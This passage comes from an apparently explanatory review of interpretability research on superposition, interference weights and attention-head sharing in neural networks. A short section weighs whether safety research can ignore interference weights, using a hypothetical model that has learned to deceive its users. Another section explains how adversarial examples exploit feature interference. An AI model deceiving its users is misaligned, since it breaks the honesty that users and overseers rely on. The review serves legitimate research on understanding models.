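Here I is the identity matrix. M has zeros on its diagonal and small numbers elsewhere, so it mixes a little of every other feature into each label. The original network is therefore equivalent to a plain MLP trained on ReLU(x) + Mx, and Bhagat and colleagues could vary M without changing the ReLU task.

With M = 0, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. With a random M it did, and a symmetric random M reproduced the original results almost exactly. As the typical size of M's entries increased from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell until the size reached about 0.03, then rose.

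To test whether mixing only helped training find a good solution that also works on clean labels, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued its training with M = 0. The loss went straight back to the naive level.

The weights also gave evidence of M's role. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M only stretches, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. The neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive λ.

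A short calculation suggests why. Fifty neurons can write to only 50 of the output's 100 dimensions, so the network always misses part of the label. Without mixing, the label is almost equally large in every direction, so the network misses about half of it whichever 50 dimensions it writes to. Mixing multiplies the label's average squared size along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 + 2λ + 2λ², which is 1.78 for λ = 0.3 but only 0.58 for λ = −0.3. A network that writes to the directions with positive λ therefore misses only the smaller parts of the label. For the original embedding, this reasoning gives a lowest possible loss of about 0.058, close to the trained model's 0.06. It also explains why too much mixing hurts, since the factor rises again when λ falls below −½.

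The evidence has gaps. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs without reported seeds or error bars. In addition, 0.0833 is the naive loss for clean labels, so it isn't an exact baseline when M is not zero. Bhagat and colleagues constructed weights from M alone that reached a loss below 0.0833 but did not match the trained network, so they did not claim a complete explanation. Still, the clean-label and retraining tests are strong evidence that the advantage came from mixing.

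The same calculation shows that the original test could not have worked. If features are active 2% of the time, no network with 50 neurons can beat the naive squared error on clean labels by even 1%, whether or not it shares neurons. Failure to beat 0.0833 therefore doesn't rule out computation in superposition. Detecting shared neurons requires looking at how the network distributes its errors and what its weights do.

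### Why squared error favours dropping half the features

Suppose one feature is active with value 1, and a network shares its 50 neurons evenly among all 100 features. It outputs g for the active feature, and some of the signal leaks into the other 99 outputs. The bound on overlapping arrows from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* limits how small this leakage can be. For 100 features and 50 neurons, the squared leaks add up to at least g², so the total squared error is at least

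(1 − g)² + g²

The minimum is ½, at g = ½. A network that drops half the features has an error of 0 on the features it keeps and 1 on those it drops, which also averages ½. Sharing neurons can therefore at best match dropping half the features in this case. When several features are active, shared neurons can introduce further errors that dedicated neurons avoid, which favours dropping half.

Raising the errors to the fourth power changes the result, because one large error then costs much more than many small ones. If the leakage spreads evenly, each inactive output is wrong by about g/10, and the total becomes

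(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99

This reaches its minimum of about 0.006 at g ≈ 0.82. Dropping half the features still gives an average loss of ½. A fourth-power loss therefore strongly favors sharing neurons during training.

### The fourth-power model

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used L⁴ loss after Lucius Bushnaq, one of the original model's creators, suggested changing the loss. They also removed the residual connection, so that the labels were exactly ReLU(x), and made each feature active 2% of the time.

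Under squared error, their network learned only half the features. Under the fourth-power loss, it learned all 100 about equally well. To measure how evenly the errors were spread, they divided the standard deviation of the features' squared errors by the mean. This ratio is 0 if all errors are equal, and 1 if half the features have no error and the others have equal errors. The squared-error network scored 0.999. Networks trained with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 scored between 0.028 and 0.046, so the exponent doesn't have to be 4.

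The fourth-power loss of the naive solution was 28 times that of the trained network. Adding a constant offset to the outputs of the ignored features reduced this ratio only to 26.

The weights form a simple code. Each feature has large positive input weights, averaging 0.34, to between five and seven neurons, which form its codeword. Its weights to the other neurons average −0.02. When only that feature is active and its value is positive, its codeword neurons turn on and the rest stay at zero. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so the pattern of active neurons identifies the feature, although no single neuron does.

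The output weights, or decoder, turn this pattern back into features. They are almost a scaled copy of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing the input weights. An exact inverse is impossible because 50 numbers cannot determine 100. The trained decoder and the scaled pseudoinverse had a cosine similarity of 0.996, and replacing the decoder with the scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%.

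Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the code by swapping codewords. For every pair of features i and j with codewords of the same length, they took the activations that feature i produces on its own neurons and placed them on feature j's neurons. The largest output was always feature j's. Which neurons are active therefore determines which output is largest, and the exact activation strengths matter little.

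They also replaced the network's 10,000 weights with weights computed from only the list of codewords and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a codeword, another for neurons outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse decoder. The resulting network had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. A designed code with five neurons per feature and little overlap did about as well, at 1.12 times the loss. Codes whose overlaps had not been reduced had 1.7 to 2 times the loss. Having short codewords that rarely overlap therefore seems to matter more than which particular codewords the trained network uses.

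Sharing also reduced the network's output for an active feature to about 0.81 of the correct value, close to the 0.82 that the calculation predicts. The lower value reduced the leakage into inactive outputs.

This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in one layer with a suitable loss. The explanation is incomplete. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller input weights, but this accounts for only about two thirds of the variation in those weights. A larger network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't check whether it used the same code. Heimersheim also co-authored the original paper and the refutation, so the three studies are not fully independent.

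Even in this well-understood network, the neurons don't divide cleanly among the functions. An analyst can list the neurons that compute each ReLU, but removing any one of those neurons affects about 11 functions.

### Other solutions that training finds

Gibson (2026, *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*) independently found a similar code in a network trained on a different task. The network receives a small set of tokens with random positive strengths. It must assign equal probability to each of these tokens and none to the others, even though the vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The training loss measures the difference between probability distributions, which makes it closer to the loss used to train language models than a squared or fourth-power error is.

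A Bloom filter is a compact way to record which items belong to a set. Each item is assigned a few positions in a list of bits, and adding the item switches those bits on. Looking up an item means checking whether all its bits are on. An item in the set always passes this check, but an absent item also passes if other items have switched on all its bits.

Gibson's network appears to work the same way. Each token has a random-looking set of positions, and the input and output weights use the same set. The hidden layer evens out the strengths at the active positions, so its output mainly indicates which positions are active. A token gets a high logit if all its positions are active and a much lower one if even one is inactive. When an absent token's positions all happened to be active, it received about the same probability as the correct tokens, like a false positive in a Bloom filter.

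Unusually, this network works better when the tokens in the input share positions, because they then occupy fewer positions in total and are less likely to cover those of an absent token. Too much overlap across the whole vocabulary, however, would make tokens hard to tell apart. Gibson's explanation doesn't fully account for how evenly the network distributes probability, and he says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

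Training doesn't always produce sparse codes like these. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute every pairwise AND of their inputs. The networks learned a dense circuit with two-valued weights instead of the sparse random connections in Hänni and colleagues' construction. By contrast, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, explained several small trained networks by reading overlapping sparse codes from the weights alone.

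A network can also do a lot with few neurons without using superposition. In *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, a network trained to memorize pairs of names used the expected superposition mechanism in some neurons and a different encoding in others. A handmade version of the different encoding could memorize any number of pairs with two neurons. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) argues more generally that several mechanisms are compatible with a layer much narrower than its number of features. Counting features and neurons is therefore not enough to show that a network computes in superposition.

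### Evidence from language models

Researchers don't have a list of the functions a language model computes, so they can't check whether there are more functions than neurons. They can instead look for side effects of computation in superposition. Such computation needs some way to remove small errors, and *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) proposes a test based on this requirement.

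They disturb a model's activations and measure how strongly the model responds. They describe each disturbance as a combination of candidate feature directions with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on, and model the response as a function of

(|c₁|ᵖ + |c₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

They then estimate p. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and two disturbances each have length 1, one along a single direction and the other spread equally over 100. If p = 2, both have size 1 by this measure, but if p = 4, the spread-out disturbance has size 0.32 while the concentrated one still has size 1. One would expect a value above 2 from a model that suppresses many small errors but responds to one large change in a feature.

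The estimates were above 2 for candidate directions from contrasts, sparse autoencoders, and a search method called MELBO. The result for contrastive directions held in six language models from different families. This is encouraging evidence of error correction, but it does not show how many functions the models compute, and a model might suppress small errors for other reasons. MELBO searches for directions that have large effects on a model, which may make a high p more likely.

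The little evidence about the number of circuits suggests less crowding. Bushnaq has described very early results from splitting the weights of models like GPT-2 small into rank-1 pieces, each reading from one direction and writing to one direction. He rarely saw more pieces than neurons in a layer. GPT-2 small has 3,072 MLP neurons per layer, so a quadratic limit would allow millions, ignoring constant factors. He expects wider models to have more circuits relative to their neurons but doubts that any real model approaches the theoretical limit.

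This was an informal remark without published counts, and the result could depend on the splitting method, which might merge pieces or miss rare ones. The result fits the earlier suggestion that many facts share lookups. But even if a layer has fewer circuits than neurons, each circuit can span many neurons, so a small number of circuits would not mean that each has its own neurons.

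## Connections that belong to no circuit

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of shared neurons by describing a computation in terms of features. Even with a perfect list of a model's features, each with one clear meaning, they would still have to work out which features act on which. Those connections run through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. The connections therefore overlap too, and some of the strongest do nothing useful.

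### Weight superposition

The small language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) illustrates how crowded a model's virtual weights are. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. There are 16.8 million direct connections from each current token to the score of each possible next token, but the two matrices that determine them, the embedding and the unembedding, contain only 2.1 million numbers.

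Training can't adjust each connection separately. Strengthening the connection from "New" to "York" also changes the connections between other tokens whose directions overlap with those two. Researchers call this weight superposition, and it creates interference weights. Better features would not remove the interference weights in this example, because the connections run between tokens, whose meaning is already clear.

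### Two definitions

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, propose two ways to define an interference weight. One compares the network with an ideal version in which the features don't have to share dimensions. If U is the matrix of virtual weights, then

U = ideal weights + interference weights

so interference is whatever separates the observed weights from the ideal ones. This assumes that the two parts simply add up, which may not always be true.

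The other definition depends on what a connection does for the network. For the connection from feature j to feature i, let

ΔL(Uᵢⱼ) = loss without the connection − loss with it

If ΔL is positive, the connection is real. If it is zero or negative, the connection is interference.

The definitions can conflict even in the pentagon, where five features share two dimensions. In an ideal network each feature would affect only its own output, so the connection of 0.309 from feature 1 to feature 2 is pure interference by the first definition. Suppose an analyst removes that connection and keeps the bias of −0.309. Nothing changes when feature 1 is active alone, since the bias and the ReLU already block the false reading. When features 1 and 2 are both active, feature 2's output gets worse, because the connection was helping to cancel the bias. The same output improves when features 1 and 3 are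 both active. If the features' strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the pairs are equally common, the damage is about six times the improvement. The connection therefore lowers the loss, which makes it real by the second definition.

The second definition is easier to apply to a language model, where nobody knows the ideal weights. Turner and colleagues use it for that model.

### Real and interference weights in toy models

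Olah and colleagues returned to the 2022 toy model, which compresses a list of features and restores it with a ReLU. They treated it as a collection of simple circuits, each copying one feature to its own output. With 100 features, the ideal matrix from features to outputs has 100 ones on the diagonal and 9,900 zeros elsewhere.

The network had only 20 dimensions, so it could not produce that matrix. If it stores all 100 features as vectors of length 1, the total squared overlap between different features must be at least 100 × 80/20 = 400. Spread over the 9,900 connections that should be zero, this total makes a typical interference weight about 0.2 in size. The real weights are all close to 1, so an analyst could separate the two groups by size alone.

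Each feature was active 2% of the time. Olah and colleagues stopped training early because this made the results look more like those from language models. They then trained a second network from a different random seed and plotted its weights against those of the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but an interference weight in one network was unrelated to the same weight in the other. When they trained the networks for longer, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still didn't agree. This is probably because both networks learned the same task, but the overlaps between features depended on how the features happened to be arranged in each network.

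Anthropic researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2023, when they compared two small language models for *Towards Monosemanticity*. But the paper also describes a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) whose real and interference weights overlapped in size. This can happen whenever real connections differ in strength. If interference weights are typically about 0.2, an analyst can't recognise a real weight of 0.1 by its size.

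To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying task with

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a random matrix and v is a constant negative bias. They compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions. A divides the features into eight blocks of 16 and connects only some of the features within each block, with strengths between 0 and 1. At least 14,336 of the 16,384 ideal weights are therefore zero. The trained network used one matrix to compress the features and another to read them out, and its real and interference weights overlapped substantially in size. No threshold could separate them.

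This demonstrates that the problem can arise but does not measure how common it is. Olah and colleagues had to search for settings that produced the pattern, and it disappeared when training ran to convergence. They call the whole note preliminary and ask readers to have little confidence in its claims.

They also tried two groups of 100 features that never occur together. The connections between the groups varied more in strength than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. As in Costa and Tolooshams' autoencoders, training put little pressure on the model to separate features that never occur together.

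### A language model with every connection written out

Turner and colleagues then looked for interference weights in a real but very small transformer, which they trained on English text and code. It has about 2.9 million parameters and a single layer, with four attention heads and an MLP block of 1,024 neurons. It has no normalisation step, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices and its virtual weights are the same for every input.

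To avoid polysemantic neurons, they trained a transcoder with 4,096 features. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active layer that imitates the MLP block with more interpretable units. They then multiplied out the matrices to obtain every direct connection between the model's tokens, positions, features and logits. These connections form six families.

| Family | What each weight connects | Number of weights |
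|---|---|---|
| Tokens → Logits | the current token or position to the score of a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Features → Logits | a transcoder feature to the score of a possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → OV → Logits | a token or position that a head attends to, to the score of a possible next token | 83.9 million |
| Tokens → Features | the current token or position to a transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
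| Tokens → OV → Features | a token or position that a head attends to, to a transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
| QK | two tokens or positions to the attention that a head pays from one to the other | 104.9 million |

Together these make about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. The expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original if a separate correction offsets the transcoder's errors.

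### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Suppose the weight adds the amounts a = (a₁, a₂, …) to the logits, and the model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities p = (p₁, p₂, …). Then

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

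E is the average over positions in the training text. Var_p(a) is the variance of the added amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability. It is zero if the weight adds the same amount to every logit, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. F is the Fisher information matrix. The whole expression approximates the KL divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities with the weight differ from those without it.

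For a weight w that affects only one logit, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability of the token whose logit it changes. A large weight can therefore have little effect if it points to a token that the rest of the model makes very unlikely. With s = 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. A weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 200 times as much.

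Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed, which is ΔL from the second definition. The loss at each position is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, measured in nats. For a weight that affects one logit, removing it changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if that token comes next

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) if it doesn't

For a positive weight, the first expression is at least zero and the second is at most zero, so the weight helps when its token comes next and hurts otherwise. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so determining whether the average effect is positive takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for every weight over about 537 million tokens, but could measure helpfulness across all six families only for samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

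### When the strongest connection is useless

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The prediction combines three paths. The direct path from the current token and its position scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

The largest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set, so this weight never helps and makes the loss worse whenever it affects the output. If training could have set this connection separately, we would not expect it to be large. This is strong evidence of weight superposition in a trained transformer. A badly chosen feature can't be the cause, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

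The weight does little damage because other paths keep "utions" unlikely after "IN". Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from the same token. When Turner and colleagues sorted the connections by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

Large weights are sometimes informative. For example, one transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the scores of the East Asian full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list.

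One feature responds to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are irrelevant or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down, but some harmful weights remain among the most effective ones, because effectiveness measures the size of a weight's influence, not whether that influence helps.

In another case, two large effects cancelled each other. One feature responds to line breaks in blocks of code, yet its largest positive inputs from the Tokens → Features family come from positions in the text. The same positions also act on the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two inputs add up to a nearly constant amount. Earlier code tokens turn the feature on through attention, and strong negative weights from other white-space tokens stop it from responding to those tokens. An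 analyst who followed only the largest positive weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

### Why the model stays hard to read

If most interference weights have little effect, researchers might be able to delete them and read the circuits from the remaining weights. Turner and colleagues removed weights starting with the least effective. Removing 45% raised the loss by only 0.00015 nats, removing 70% raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the model's loss is 3.38 nats, while guessing evenly among all tokens would give 8.32. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more than removing the least effective first. But once only 1% of the weights remained, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse even when the least effective weights were removed first.

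The remaining weights are still far too many to inspect. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The 47.6% figure overstates the share of useful connections, because a weight with a negligible effect can have a slightly positive mean by chance. But helpful weights whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero still make up tens of percent of the sample, which amounts to tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model.

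Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping the most helpful 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and that preserving 99% would take 13.6%. The smaller group still contains about eight million weights, nearly three times the original model's parameter count. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many together could have a different effect.

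In the same sample, the combined harm of the harmful weights was only about 8% of the combined help of the helpful ones, so harmful connections are a small part of the difficulty. Even if researchers could find and delete all of them, they would still have an enormous number of weak connections that each help a little.

Turner and colleagues blame the basis, the set of units between which they measure connections. They doubt that a better score would help much, because helpfulness already measures what such a score would try to predict. The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose 100 tokens that end French words all raise the scores of 100 tokens that begin French words. Connecting each pair of tokens directly takes 10,000 connections, all of which may be helpful. Routing them through a single unit that represents the end of a French word takes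 only 200.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet found a basis in which the model becomes sparse. The transcoder has several polysemantic features, and the four attention heads probably have several roles each, so there is room for improvement. But much of the computation may be dense in any basis. The model had also seen only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so a model trained for longer could have a different share of interference weights.

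### Cheaper scores for larger models

Measuring each connection's effect on the loss is impractical in a large model, because ten million features have about 100 trillion possible pairs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead used scores that take less computation, based on which features are active together.

A cross-layer transcoder replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer research model. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The virtual weight Vᵢⱼ from feature i to feature j is the dot product of the sum of what i writes before j's layer and the direction that j reads. One feature, labelled "say a game name", had large virtual weights connecting it to many features with no apparent relation to games.

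The appendix to *Circuit Tracing* examines how many connections an 18-layer model could be using. The analysis covered all incoming and outgoing connections of 1,000 features that appeared in the model's calculations for addition problems, over about 150 million tokens. If two features are never active on the same token, the connection between them probably never affects the later feature. For small weights, the share of pairs that were ever active together was often below 10%. Even among the strongest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion went unused. Turner and colleagues attribute this result to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger Anthropic model, but the appendix reports it for the 18-layer model.

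A connection that looks unused is not necessarily interference. It may matter only on rare inputs that the sample didn't include. A strong negative connection can also look unused, because a feature that always prevents another from activating will never be active at the same time as it.

The simpler of the two scores is expected residual attribution (ERA). If aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the earlier and later features, then

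ERA = E[aᵢ, counted only where aⱼ > 0] × Vᵢⱼ

This is the average strength of the connection over all tokens, and it is zero if the features are never active together. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues also defined a target-weighted version (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens where the later feature is strongly active:

TWERA = (E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) × Vᵢⱼ

The fraction is a weighted average of the earlier feature's activation. Dividing by E[aⱼ] also keeps a later feature from scoring low merely because it is rare. When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA, many unrelated features disappeared from the top of the list, while a similar feature and one about ultimate frisbee remained.

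TWERA also gave high scores to many connections with extremely small virtual weights. A virtual weight of 0.05 gets a score of 1 if the earlier feature's activation averages 20 where the later feature is active, while a virtual weight of 5 gets only 0.5 if that average is 0.1. The scores can therefore reflect which features occur together more than how the model connects them. *Circuit Insights* (2025) similarly criticizes the scores for depending on the text used to compute them, which means they no longer describe the weights alone.

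Both scores also miss connections that keep a feature switched off. Effectiveness handles these connections better because Turner and colleagues recompute whether a feature would have been active without the weight, but they found that effectiveness and expected attribution gave similar results overall. In toy models, Olah and colleagues tested four easier-to-compute substitutes for ΔL: the size of the weight, the two attribution scores, and how often the connection is used. The substitutes looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they recovered than by how many of the real weights they found. A score that is easy to compute may therefore be enough to find a circuit's main connections, even if it misses many minor ones.

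Another option is to limit the analysis to a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on at least ten of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the connections between those features made sense. This removes connections to features that play no part in addition, but the resulting description no longer covers everything the model does. Ameisen and colleagues mostly relied instead on attribution graphs, which show the connections in use on a single prompt.

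### Whether safety research can ignore interference weights

Olah and colleagues think that alignment research, which is about the goals and dispositions a model has acquired, can probably ignore interference weights or at least give them much less attention. Training keeps real weights because they reduce the loss, while interference weights are mostly noise left over from compression. If a model had learned to deceive its users, one would expect that behaviour to come from connections that training strengthened. Turner and colleagues' results support this to some extent. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in their sample.

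But these scores are averages over training text, so a method that deletes connections that look unused could delete one that matters only in a rare and dangerous situation. Olah and colleagues are not fully convinced that researchers can ignore interference weights. They suggest that whether they can may determine if it is possible to describe a whole model's mechanisms.

Interference weights are more worth keeping when studying adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a model fail. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that these changes exploit interference. In the network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps between a target feature and the other 99 add up to about 4. An attacker can spread a change of total length 0.1 over those 99 features, in proportion to their overlaps, so that each moves by about 0.01 on average. The target feature's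 reading then shifts by 0.1 × √4 = 0.2, even though the attacker has not changed that feature directly. Ordinary inputs almost never combine so many small changes this way.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack. They trained 30 networks of the same size with different levels of sparsity. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Training networks on attacked inputs to make them more robust also reduced superposition. In the examples Gorton and Lewis compared, the average interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one.

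Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but a weaker one raised it only to 128. They could not change superposition directly in a real model, so they could not tell how much of the model's vulnerability comes from superposition.

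Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which attack should be best in a simple linear classifier with more classes than dimensions. If the matrix W_e compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions for the correct class and the wrong one, the best change to the input is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

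Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. This close match is expected, because in a linear network the formula gives the direction in which the wrong class gains fastest on the correct one. The success rate of attacks transferred between networks is more informative. It rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more similar. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted patterns in image classifiers with a narrow layer near the output. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can have other causes.

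None of these experiments used language models, so they don't show how much interference contributes to attacks on chatbots. But they give researchers a reason to keep a record of the connections they remove. A circuit without those connections may accurately describe how a model handles ordinary text but fail to predict what the model will do when an attacker chooses the input.

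## Attention heads with several roles

In most published circuits, including the 26-head IOI circuit, the nodes are whole attention heads. A head in GPT-2 small can carry 64 numbers from one position to another, which is enough for several unrelated jobs. One job can also depend on several heads.

### Where to attend and what to copy

A head makes two calculations. First, its QK matrix compares the residual stream at the current position q (the query) with the stream at each available position k (the keys):

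score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

A softmax function turns the scores into attention weights A(q, k), which are positive and add up to 1. The OV matrix then determines what the head writes:

output(q) = Σ A(q, k) W_OV x_k, summed over all positions k

Anthropic separated the two calculations this way in its 2021 mathematical framework. Researchers call them the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The OV circuit treats each position separately, so what it copies from one position cannot depend on the others.

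Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated behaviours. Earlier research had found that it measures the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text it also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours cover most of the examples that Luger and colleagues inspected, and the head's query, key and output activations form separate clusters for them. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that their other analyses had not revealed.

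This head is polysemantic, but that doesn't prove superposition. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later components need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head can write each behaviour along a different direction, which lets later components distinguish the behaviours using that head's output alone. Attention superposition is the stronger hypothesis that single functions are also spread across several heads, each of which serves other functions.

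### Two heads that share a task

In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe trained a one-layer transformer with two heads and no MLP on sequences of whole numbers from 0 to 11. When the last number is 0, exactly two earlier numbers are from 1 to 4, and this pair determines the next number. Order doesn't matter and a number can pair with itself, so there are ten pairs, each with its own arbitrary answer. For example, 1 and 4 lead to 3, while 3 and 3 lead to 7. Sequences that don't end in 0 are noise. The task is called OV-coherent because the position that receives the information always holds the token 0. The task is difficult because what a head should copy from a 3 depends on the other number in the pair.

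The network solved the task perfectly. Each head attends to one number, chosen by a fixed order of priority. Head 0 attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. Head 1 has the reverse order, so when the two numbers differ, the heads attend to different ones.

The order of priority also narrows down the number that a head doesn't attend to. If head 0 attends to 4, the sequence contains no 2 or 3, so the other number must be 1 or 4. The head then raises the scores of only those two answers.

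| Number attended to | Pairs whose answers head 0 raises | Pairs whose answers head 1 raises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (1,4) |
| 2 | (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4) | (2,2) |
| 3 | (1,3), (3,3), (3,4) | (2,3), (3,3) |
| 4 | (1,4), (4,4) | (2,4), (3,4), (4,4) |

Suppose the sequence contains 3 and 4. Head 0 attends to 3 and head 1 attends to 4. Each head raises the scores of three answers, but only the answer for (3,4) is raised by both, so it gets the highest total. The same method works for all ten pairs. Guessing at random among the answers head 0 raises would be right only about 37% of the time.

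Neither head can be understood by itself. In head 0, attending to 4 supports the answer for (1,4) but not the one for (3,4). This difference comes from the QK circuit's order of priority and from what head 1 adds, not from anything in the OV circuit.

However, the network didn't need two heads. Greenspan and Wynroe note that a single head with at least four dimensions can solve the task, because it can carry each of the four numbers in its own direction. Each head in this example had five dimensions. The example therefore shows how two heads can share a function, but not that they did so because the network had too few heads. Two heads with only one dimension each also solved the task perfectly, by a method that is harder to understand.

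*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives another possible reason to use several heads. It proves that dividing a fixed number of key dimensions among several heads can increase the number of relations a layer recognises, even if each query has only one target. The gain comes from reducing interference between overlapping embeddings.

### The same heads in different tasks

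*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium. A Colored Objects prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. The two circuits had 32 distinct heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) were in both.

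Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to choose which of several candidates to copy. In IOI, three inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, and another head lowers that name's score. In Colored Objects, three other heads gather information from the question and steer the copying heads towards the right colour.

The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their signal over all the colours, and the model got only 49.6% of answers right. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the circuit behave more like the IOI circuit, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. Later heads changed as expected from their roles in IOI. This experiment is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap, which depends on the 2% cutoff.

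But Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks that they expected to need similar processing, and they note that the circuit for a greater-than task shares almost nothing with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions that such studies show reuse can occur but don't justify assuming it elsewhere.

A shared head can produce different outputs in different tasks. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for "lexical task heads", whose outputs describe the task when converted directly into words. They compared prompts that give an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that give examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were shared between the two styles.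 One of them, head 25 in layer 16, outputs words like "cities" for both styles of capital-city prompt but "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker.

The criterion was loose, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched a list of task terms on at least 10% of prompts. The patching tests are more convincing. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average activations from either style and put them into bare prompts, such as "Japan:", that the model had answered wrongly. Activations from both styles raised accuracy by similar amounts, while activations from a related task did not have the same effect.

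Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, separate what a head responds to from how its output affects later parts. Their prompts state whether each of three connections, A→B, B→C and A→C, is present. One instruction asks whether there is a path from A through B to C, and another asks about the direct connection from A to C. The facts stay the same. In five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, Mohapatra and Bassett followed three heads, H1 to H3, and one later point in the residual stream. They pushed each head's output up and down by an amount δ and measured the response z at each later site:

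influence = (z⁺ − z⁻) / 2δ

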